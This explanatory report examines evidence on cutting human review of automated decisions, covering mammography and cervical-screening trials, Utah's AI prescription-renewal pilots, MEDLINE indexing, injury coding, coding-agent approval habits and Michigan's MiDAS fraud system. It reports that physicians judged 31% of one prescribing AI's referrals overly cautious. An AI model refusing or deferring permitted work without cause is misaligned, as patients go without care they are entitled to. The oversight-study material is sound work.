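In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped these radiologists spot suspicious areas.

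The researchers first checked safety in 80,033 of the women, to make sure that detection had not dropped. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. False alarms occurred in 1.5% of women in both groups.

A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while radiologists did 44% less reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives both figures. A 44% reduction implies that about one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

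MASAI removed the second radiologist for most women and gave the remaining one AI support, so the 29% is the combined effect of the two changes. The trial had no group in which two radiologists worked with AI support, so we do not know how many more cancers a second reader would have found.

### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

The number of cancers found at screening is a weak test of reduced reading, because it leaves out any cancer the reader misses. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate can include cancers the reader missed, because a woman who finds a lump will usually see a doctor regardless of how many radiologists read her last mammogram.

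*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's non-inferiority margin of 20% required the upper limit to be below 1.20, and the result met that requirement.

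The trial passed narrowly, and only because the AI-supported group had fewer interval cancers. If each group had had 93, the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have failed, even with more than 100,000 women. Passing also does not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers.

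Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, so no reader could have found them. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists looked back at the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them by whether they showed nothing, minimal signs or a cancer that the readers had missed. Invisible cancers make the two groups of a trial look more alike. If they were half of all interval cancers, a 20% rise in the total would mean a 40% rise in the ones that reading can prevent.

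Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Most of this gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. With as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%.

In the AI group, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 may be cancers that double reading would have found at the next round, or cancers that would never have made the woman ill. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next round would help show which explanation is right, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find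 then.

The claims office could look for a similar outcome. If the AI estimates storm damage from photographs, the builder's final invoice arrives whether or not an examiner read the draft. But invoices, like interval cancers, appear late and reveal only some of the possible errors.

### The Danish rollout

The Capital Region of Denmark reduced human reading of mammograms across its whole screening programme in November 2021. Two radiologists had previously read every mammogram. After the change, one senior radiologist read those the AI scored as probably normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The region began with a cut-off score of 5 and raised it to 7 in May 2022, which sent more mammograms to a single reader. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened in the year or so before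 the change with those screened in the 11 months after it.

| | Before (60,751 women) | After (58,246 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Share of invasive cancers that were 1 cm or smaller | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| Median time since previous screening | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings, so about two-thirds of the women had a single reader. They also found 18% more cancers, but the women had waited 18% longer since their previous screening (last row of the table), which gave cancers more time to develop. If the number of detectable cancers grows roughly in line with the wait, the delay alone could account for the whole increase.

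The delay does not easily explain the other improvements. A longer wait should produce larger tumours, but a greater share of them were small, and there is no obvious reason why a delay would reduce false alarms. So AI support probably helped. But Lauritzen and colleagues followed some women for only 180 days, which is too short to count interval cancers. Lauritzen said that long-term outcomes and the risk of overdiagnosis needed more research, according to RSNA's *AI detects more breast cancers*.

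### Parallel-group, cluster and stepped-wedge designs

Randomised designs can separate the effect of less review from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, which a before-and-after comparison cannot do. Randomised designs differ in which other problems they solve.

In a **parallel-group trial** such as MASAI, randomization determines how each case is handled, and both groups run over the same period. A longer wait between screenings or a change in the kind of women who attended would therefore have affected both groups equally.

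Randomising individual cases can miss effects that arise only when a whole workplace changes. Suppose the claims office releases a random half of its claims without review. The clerks who prepare the files do not know which claims an examiner will see, so they have no reason to become more or less careful. Their care might well change once review ended for every claim. The same examiners might also carry habits from one group of claims to the other.

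A **cluster trial** randomises whole sites, such as branches or hospitals. Everyone at a site works under the same rule, so the results include their reactions to it, and habits are less likely to spread between groups. The results are less precise, however, because claims from the same branch resemble each other. With m claims per branch and a share ρ of the variation in errors lying between branches, a cluster trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many claims as a trial that randomises claims one by one to reach the same precision. For 20 branches with 500 claims each and a ρ of only 1%, the factor is about 6, so the 10,000 claims give the same precision as about 1,670 claims randomised one by one.

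In a **stepped-wedge trial**, every site starts with full review and moves to reduced review at a date set by lot.

| Branch | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drawn | Full | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Second drawn | Full | Full | Reduced | Reduced |
| Third drawn | Full | Full | Full | Reduced |

This design suits an organisation that intends to reduce review everywhere but cannot do so at once. The lottery stops managers from starting with their best branch. From April to September, some branches have full review while others do not, so analysts can distinguish the effect of the change from a bad quarter for the whole company. They can also compare each branch with its own past.

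The design has two weaknesses for this purpose. If errors build up slowly after full review ends, only the first branch will have gone without it long enough to show the buildup. And if the outcome takes two years to measure, as with interval cancers, all three branches will have reduced their review before the first branch's results are known.

### MAVARIC, an early trial with cervical slides

Screening programmes faced the same question well before current AI. Laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer traditionally search a whole slide for abnormal cells under a microscope. By the 2000s, two commercial systems could scan the slide and show the screener either 10 or 22 fields that were most likely to contain such cells, so the screener looked at much less of the slide.

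In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested these systems on 72,837 samples from Greater Manchester. Each system needed its own slide preparation method, and a general practice could not use both, so the researchers randomised practices between the two. They then randomised individual slides, a third to manual reading only and two-thirds to both manual and automation-assisted reading. When a slide was read both ways, the worse result decided the woman's care. Every slide was still read manually, so MAVARIC is closer to a paired study than to MASAI.

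The target was abnormal tissue serious enough to treat, known as CIN2 or worse. Among slides read both ways, doctors confirmed 707 such cases.

| | Automation-assisted reading positive | Automation-assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Automation-assisted reading found 608 cases and manual reading found 660, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). If manual reading detects 79% of all cases, as an earlier estimate suggested, sensitivity falls by 6.3 percentage points with automation. Staff could screen 60–80% more slides a day with the automated systems, but Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing them.

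The manual-only group served as a check on whether staff read slides more carefully when those slides also had an automated reading, which would have biased the comparison against automated reading. This seems unlikely, because the screeners did not know which slides had both readings and the manual-only group had a slightly higher rate of confirmed cases.

The researchers re-examined 61 slides on which manual reading had found an abnormality that automation-assisted reading had missed. In 46 of them, the system had displayed the abnormal cells but the screener had overlooked them. Some of the cells lay at the edge of the field, and staff described the work as monotonous. Inexperience was probably not the cause, because disagreements were as frequent at the end of the three years as at the beginning. A replay that counted every displayed abnormality as found would have recorded only 15 of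 these 61 misses.

A Scottish trial described by Kitchener and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Researchers randomised about 110,000 samples to manual reading or to one of the two systems, without a second reading for comparison. Staff graded 1.38% of samples as seriously abnormal by manual reading and 1.45% with automation, and the researchers judged the system safe. But they compared the grades staff gave the slides, not the tissue diagnoses. If staff using the system missed some abnormal slides and overgraded some harmless ones, the two rates could still be similar.

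Later evidence is more favourable to automation. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) summarise the evidence as showing that computer-assisted screening is equal to manual screening overall, though results vary. MAVARIC's 8% loss may therefore be specific to its systems, its laboratory or the way its staff worked.

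### Cases that no person would read

One of the two systems in MAVARIC could also mark slides as needing no further review, and it was better at this than at helping people read the other slides quickly. It marked 22% of slides, which contained 10 of the 321 cases (3.1%) of CIN2 or worse among the slides it had ranked. Among routine screening samples, the marked slides contained 2 of 222 cases (less than 1%). These are minimum figures, because the researchers knew of a case only if the woman had gone on to a hospital examination. Even so, Kitchener and colleagues thought this use deserved further consideration.

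Staff still read all of those slides during the trial, so the 3.1% is an estimate of what would have happened. The same applies to a recent Spanish breast screening trial. According to an abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the trial included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two strategies in parallel to each of them. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that about 70% of mammograms were in this group. Two radiologists with AI support read the other 30%, and the total workload was 64% lower.

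The partly autonomous strategy found over 15% more cancers and led to about 14% more recalls, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. The 15% is a net gain, so the strategy could have missed cancers in the 70% of cases that radiologists didn't read, as long as radiologists with AI support found enough extra ones in the other 30%. An organisation that wants to stop reading low-risk cases needs separate figures for the cancers missed and the extra cancers found. It might be able to keep the gain and avoid any losses by having its readers continue to read every case, with AI support.

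Work on chest X-rays is at an earlier stage. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a multicentre silent trial of an AI that picks out normal images.

None of these trials measured what happens when no human reads a patient's image. MASAI and the Danish programme went from two readers to one. A good result from that reduction is weak evidence about going from one to none, because removing the last reader usually adds more errors. Suppose the claims office had two examiners check each draft, each independently catching 60% of the errors. Of 500 wrong drafts, 80 would get past both. With one examiner, 200 would take effect, and with none, all 500 would. Removing the second examiner therefore adds 120 wrong decisions, and removing the last adds 300. If the two examiners tend to miss the same errors, removing the second adds fewer than 120, so the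 difference is even larger.

### How well the earlier estimates predicted these results

Estimates made under full human reading can now be compared with results from programmes that reduced it, but only roughly, because the studies used different software, thresholds and populations.

| | Estimated while full reading continued | Measured after reading was reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings saved | 44% (replay by McKinney and colleagues) | 44% (MASAI), 33.5% (Denmark) |
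| Extra cancers found at screening | 4% (ScreenTrustCAD), 17.7% (NHS simulation) | 29% (MASAI), 18% (Denmark, with a longer wait) |
| Interval cancers | AI detected 25% of them (NHS replay) | 12% fewer, with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more (MASAI) |

The workload estimates held up best. McKinney and colleagues had predicted a cut of 88% in the second reader's work, equal to 44% of all readings. That prediction comes mostly from counting the cases the rule sends to one reader, so it depends little on human behaviour.

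Detection at screening rose by more than the paired estimate suggested. One likely reason is that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD first read the images without seeing the AI's findings, while those in MASAI had its help as they read. Evidence collected under full reading may therefore have understated how much the new arrangement could improve detection here.

The estimates for interval cancers were probably too optimistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the source of the two NHS figures, tested Google's system on 115,973 archived mammograms and found that it detected a quarter of the interval cancers. In the comparison of software versions, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers. But a high score does not always lead to a recall. About one mammogram in eight in MASAI had two readers,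 and radiologists recalled only about one woman in 45, so they must have sent home most of the women with the highest score. MASAI's confidence interval rules out a 45% reduction in interval cancers but not a 25% one.

Thresholds chosen on old images may not work on new ones. When NHS researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the scores had shifted. Software updates cause the same problem. A newer version of Transpara gives its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. A hospital that applied MASAI's rule with the newer version would send a different group of women to a single reader, probably with fewer cancers among them, but MASAI did not test that arrangement.

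Predictions about the wider service can fail even when the AI works as intended. The LungIMPACT trial, at five NHS trusts, used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every image. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that patients did not receive a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, although one part of the process became faster. The trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged, so patients may have waited at a later step instead.

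## Organisations that reduced review in stages

Organisations that reduce review in everyday service write down the stages in advance, move to the next one when the results look good, and judge the AI mainly by how often its reviewers agree with it. Unlike researchers who run trials, they rarely keep some cases under the previous level of review for comparison. Utah has published unusually detailed documents about reducing review in stages for AI systems that authorise prescriptions.

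### Utah's prescription pilots

Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to suspend specific regulations for a company that wants to test an AI service. Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, was the first company to use this for prescriptions. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how the service works. A patient who needs more blood-pressure tablets proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI checks the details against an outside prescription database, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

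Physicians review the AI's work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a physician to step in, but it sets no threshold that any of these measures must meet before the next phase begins.

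Two later pilots do have such figures. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce gives the agreement rates the AI must reach. Nolla Health's AI writes first-time prescriptions, but only for acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the Nolla pilot's gates, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each phase.

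| Pilot | Physicians check every case before issue | Physicians check every case after issue | Later checks | Required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, two physicians each | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

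A hard stop is a condition that requires the AI to hand the patient over to a physician. Legion's hard stops include pregnancy, signs of mania and suicidal thoughts. An AI that prescribed an unsuitable cream to one pregnant patient could still have an agreement rate of 99%, but it would fail Nolla's second criterion. That criterion is a weaker test when few patients have a hard-stop condition, and there may be very few among the first 100.

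Legion's threshold for agreement between physicians and the AI rises from 98% to 99% when review moves from before a prescription is issued to afterwards. The higher threshold may not be a stricter test, because the agreement rate could rise even if the AI had not improved. Physicians might be less willing to disagree when doing so means contacting a patient who may already be taking the tablets.

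### From 99.2% to 91%

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The company's founders were among its authors. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases (496 of 500), but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The figures can differ because different illnesses often call for the same treatment. If one clinician diagnoses a cold and another a mild sinus infection, both may recommend rest and painkillers.

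The first results from the pilot itself were lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they cover five months and come from Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give roughly the following numbers.

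| The AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wants more information, second would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Neither would renew on the information collected | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Physician agrees | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the drop from 99.2% to 91% does not show that the AI got worse. A physician deciding on a renewal may want a recent blood test before a patient takes the same drug for another three months, while a patient with a sore throat rarely needs one. The drop does show that a high agreement rate on one kind of work is a poor predictor of the rate on another, even when the AI comes from the same company and the same profession checks its work.

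The 97% has the same flaw as the discrepant analysis described earlier, because second physicians read only the 65 recommendations that the first physician had questioned. If they had also read the 655 that the first physician accepted, and had questioned 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more disputed renewals. The rule for settling disputes also favours the AI, because approval from either physician is enough. If both had to approve, the figure could be at most 91%.

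Doctronic's AI would pass Nolla's gate at 97% but fail it at 91%, so the result would depend on which figure was used. It would fail Legion's gate at either figure, though only narrowly at 97%. The three services differ, so this comparison doesn't predict how the other two would perform. But Nolla also has two physicians for each early case, and its 95% minimum means little until someone specifies how to count cases on which they disagree.

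Some disagreement between physicians is normal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, many of the disputed renewals may reflect differences in how cautious physicians are more than mistakes by the AI. Confirming this would require two physicians to judge the same random set of requests separately. The five-month figures include second opinions only on disputed cases, where physicians are most likely to differ.

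About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had graded the disputed cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians were approving every prescription at the time, so the lack of incidents reflects their work as well as the AI's.

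In the second phase, all 65 of the questioned renewals would go to the pharmacy before a physician saw them. In the third phase, physicians would review a 5–10% sample, which would include three to seven of the 65, and one or two of the 22 that neither physician would have approved. Some of these renewals would harm no one, because a missing blood test often turns out to be normal when the patient has it.

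Doctronic may also change the AI between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now refers. This is reasonable if 87 referrals in every 1,000 requests are unnecessary, but the AI has to identify those 87 among the 280 it refers. If the company loosened the settings so that the AI approved another 100 requests, and the AI picked them no better than chance, physicians would have wanted to see 69 of them. Their agreement with the AI's renewals would then drop from 91% to about 84%. A well-designed change would lower agreement less, but the company would need new results under full review to know whether it had made one.

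### Which phase the pilots have reached

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal that the AI recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year, so Doctronic spent almost all of its initial term under full review. Its published figures therefore provide no direct evidence about renewals without a physician's prior approval.

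Nolla began its first phase on 5 October 2026. The state's summary of the Legion agreement sets out the gates but gives no results. Utah has also approved pilots by August AI, for repeat prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic-floor exercises. According to HealthDay, both need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

Press accounts of Doctronic's later phases differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, and HLTH (2026) gives a similar account. Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for 1,000 patients after it is issued. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), also describes a phase in which clinicians must review renewals soon after issue. If neither of two physicians would approve 3% of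 renewals, there would be about 30 such renewals in every 1,000. A full check would give physicians a chance to find all 30, while a 10% sample would include about three.

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives a third version, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. The agreement and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, refer to the first 250 patients in total. Doctronic's list of permitted drugs has at least nine classes, so the Becker's version would require more than 2,000 early reviews.

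It would also provide better evidence about individual drugs. The agreement covers about 190, from vitamin supplements to blood thinners. If 250 patients each renewed one prescription, there would be an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Common drugs would account for most of the renewals, and physicians might finish the first phase without seeing the AI handle some of the others. An overall agreement rate of 91% could hide a much lower rate for a drug that needs regular blood tests.

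Companies and journalists would be less likely to be confused if the current phase were always public. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to disclose their current phase in their quarterly public reports, along with the dates when they moved between phases.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that each prescription renewal gives a physician a chance to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or a new drug interaction, and check that the medicine still works. Without these checks, they wrote, patients might stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

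The state refused the next day, saying a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. Officials also said they received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot. Doctronic similarly told Axios that physicians oversaw every prescription in the first phase, with "continued physician involvement throughout", according to *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

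This reply is convincing about the first phase but does not address the objection to the later ones. The American College of Physicians, a professional body, also criticised the later phases, opposing any arrangement in which an AI approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to those phases. But some of the harm the board described would be hard to detect in the first phase, because a patient whose treatment slowly becomes unsuitable may look fine at several renewals before the problem appears. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a clinician, in person or remotely.

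Doctronic's strongest argument, made in its proposal, is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or after a few standard questions. An AI that asks every patient about side effects, allergies and other medicines might be more thorough than a hurried clinic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers the related question of whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health record, and compares that access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

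Agreement rates cannot settle this argument, because they compare the AI with physicians reviewing its work, not with ordinary renewals. If 12 of the 1,000 patients in the second phase went to hospital within 90 days, that could be good or bad, depending on how many similar patients go to hospital after a clinic renews their prescription. The state average would not be a fair comparison, because people who renew online may be healthier than average, or may use the service because they have no regular doctor. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but does not set up a comparison group of similar patients with ordinary renewals. Such a group is also needed to show benefits, such as fewer missed doses, and the Office has acknowledged that it does not yet have robust evidence of these.

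The board's objection led to changes. According to the State of Utah's presentation, officials removed one drug from Doctronic's list, arranged independent checks of the reported data and tightened the requirements on health records. HealthDay reports that they removed two drugs. Nolla met the board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. This improves on Doctronic's first phase by making the reviewers' judgements more independent of the company.

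### Indexing medical papers

The US National Library of Medicine reduced human review over about two decades. The library labels medical papers in its MEDLINE database with terms from a fixed vocabulary, so that a search for heart attacks also finds papers that use the term "myocardial infarction". From 2002, software suggested terms and human indexers decided which to use. From 2011, the software's terms for some journals served as a first draft, which an indexer corrected. In 2022, the library switched to indexing new papers automatically, with people checking only a selection.

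The change made new papers searchable by these terms much sooner. Its effect on quality is harder to measure. When indexers could see the suggestions, their final choices were not an independent standard for checking them. After 2022, most new papers no longer had a full set of terms chosen by people for comparison.

Outside researchers can still read a paper and judge whether its indexing terms fit. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (2025), and concluded that the omissions could make literature searches less reliable. Users are unlikely to report such errors, because a researcher whose search misses a relevant paper usually doesn't know it exists. Many researchers will still find the paper through words in its title or abstract, which limits the damage.

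Human indexers also overlook concepts and disagree with each other, so a list of the software's omissions does not show that the old system was better. To compare the two systems, the library could ask indexers to label a random sample of new papers without seeing the automatic terms, then have someone else judge both sets of terms without knowing which was which.

### Coding workplace injuries

For its annual survey of workplace injuries, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics turns short descriptions into codes. If an employer writes that a nurse slipped on a wet floor and sprained her wrist, the codes record her occupation, the type of injury, the part of the body and the cause. Staff once assigned all of these codes by hand. A computer assigned about 5% of them for 2014 and more than 85% for 2019.

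Experts set reference codes for a test set of descriptions, and the bureau compared both the computer's codes and its ordinary coders' codes with those. On average, the computer was more accurate. This is much stronger evidence for reducing review than a high acceptance rate among staff who had seen the computer's answers, because the bureau measured the computer and the people it would replace against the same standard.

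The bureau also expanded automatic coding gradually. The computer assigned a code only when its confidence was high enough, and staff coded the rest. As with any review limited to exceptions, staff would not see a new type of warehouse accident that the computer miscoded with high confidence unless someone also checked a random sample.

The computer learned from descriptions that staff had coded in earlier years. As it takes over the easy cases, staff produce fewer new examples, and most of those are difficult. A model trained on these alone would learn from an unusual mix of injuries. Older examples only partly solve this problem because jobs and hazards change, and descriptions coded before 2020, for instance, could not train a computer to recognise a workplace case of COVID-19.

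Automatic coding could also create false trends in the statistics. Suppose staff had recorded some wrist sprains as hand injuries and the computer codes them correctly. The published number of wrist injuries would rise even if workplaces had not changed. The bureau can distinguish the change in coding from a real change in injuries only if staff and the computer both code the same random sample of descriptions during the changeover.

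### Approval habits among users of coding agents

Review can also shrink in stages that nobody planned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before actions such as editing a file or running a command, but users can turn these requests off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users turned them off in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

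The experienced users still paid attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Many users seem to move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This replaces checks before each action with monitoring that may come too late to stop the action. That is often acceptable in programming, where a user can undo a bad edit. It is riskier if the agent deletes data or sends a message to a customer.

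The tasks also grew. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks the result once per turn may therefore be checking much more work each time. A company that approved an agent for small bug fixes could find it rewriting whole features a few months later, without anyone deciding to extend its role. The Utah agreements prevent this by listing the permitted drugs, and Doctronic would need the state's written consent to add more.

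Experienced users use automatic approval more, but this does not prove that experience is the cause. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it, while those who had a bad early experience may have left before their 750th session. Following the same users over time would partly solve this problem. To learn whether lighter checking lets through more errors, a company would also need to compare similar tasks done with and without step-by-step approval, because users probably choose automatic approval for work they consider safe.

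## Cases where human review was removed abruptly

Some organisations have ended most human review all at once because they had bought a new computer system, wanted to save money or had to send their reviewers home. Such a change can serve as a natural experiment, because it allows a comparison of results with and without review even though nobody arranged it as a study. The comparison works only if little else changed at the same time, and in the best-documented cases many other things changed too. The first two cases below involve fixed rules written into software, not AI, but the staff who lost their role had been doing work much like that of the examiners in the claims office.

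### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Under state law, fraud requires intent, so an overpayment alone is not enough. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

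In the court's account, MiDAS replaced staff judgement with an automated procedure. When it found a conflict between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as having committed fraud. It did the same to people who ticked "I needed the money" to explain their claim, even if they also denied giving false information on purpose. It then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, which the agency could take from tax refunds and wages.

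Many claimants say they never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old and kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned.

After a lawsuit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later re-examined its findings from the whole period, except for 4,955 that claimants had already appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

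| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A 2024 settlement gave $20 million to about 3,000 people whom the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system had falsely accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

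### Whether Michigan's two groups were comparable

It is unclear which findings belong in which row of the agency's table, which seems to show that an investigator roughly halved the share of bad findings. The table puts 64% of findings in the computer group, but the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings might have come from automatic decisions. The system's log listed either an employee's name or the word "batch" at each stage of a case. In one case, an employee entered a man's old answers and opened the file, and the log listed "batch" for its closing about four hours later. An agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision.

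Staff could also decide cases with the same if-then rules as the computer. Some investigators may therefore have added little judgement of their own, in which case the 41-point gap understates what independent judgement could have achieved.

Other differences between the groups could make the gap overstate the effect of removing staff. The re-examiners overturned every finding that was based on a claimant's failure to reply. These findings were probably concentrated in the computer group, because the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). If 73% of the computer's findings were based on a failure to reply, and the rest were reversed at the same 44% rate as the investigators' findings, the total would be 85%, so failures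 to reply alone could account for the whole gap. Removing staff could still have done harm, because an investigator can telephone someone who hasn't answered a letter. But some of these people had moved or did not read their post, and an investigator might not have reached them either.

A reversal also does not mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer often identified overpayments correctly, but it had no way to determine intent.

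### Reasons for the reversals

An interim count from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency helps separate the effect of a bad rule from the effect of losing reviewers. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the fraud findings made with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals.

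| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the agency divided it equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the nine weeks when she claimed benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, so some findings were reversed only because nobody could prove the case either way.

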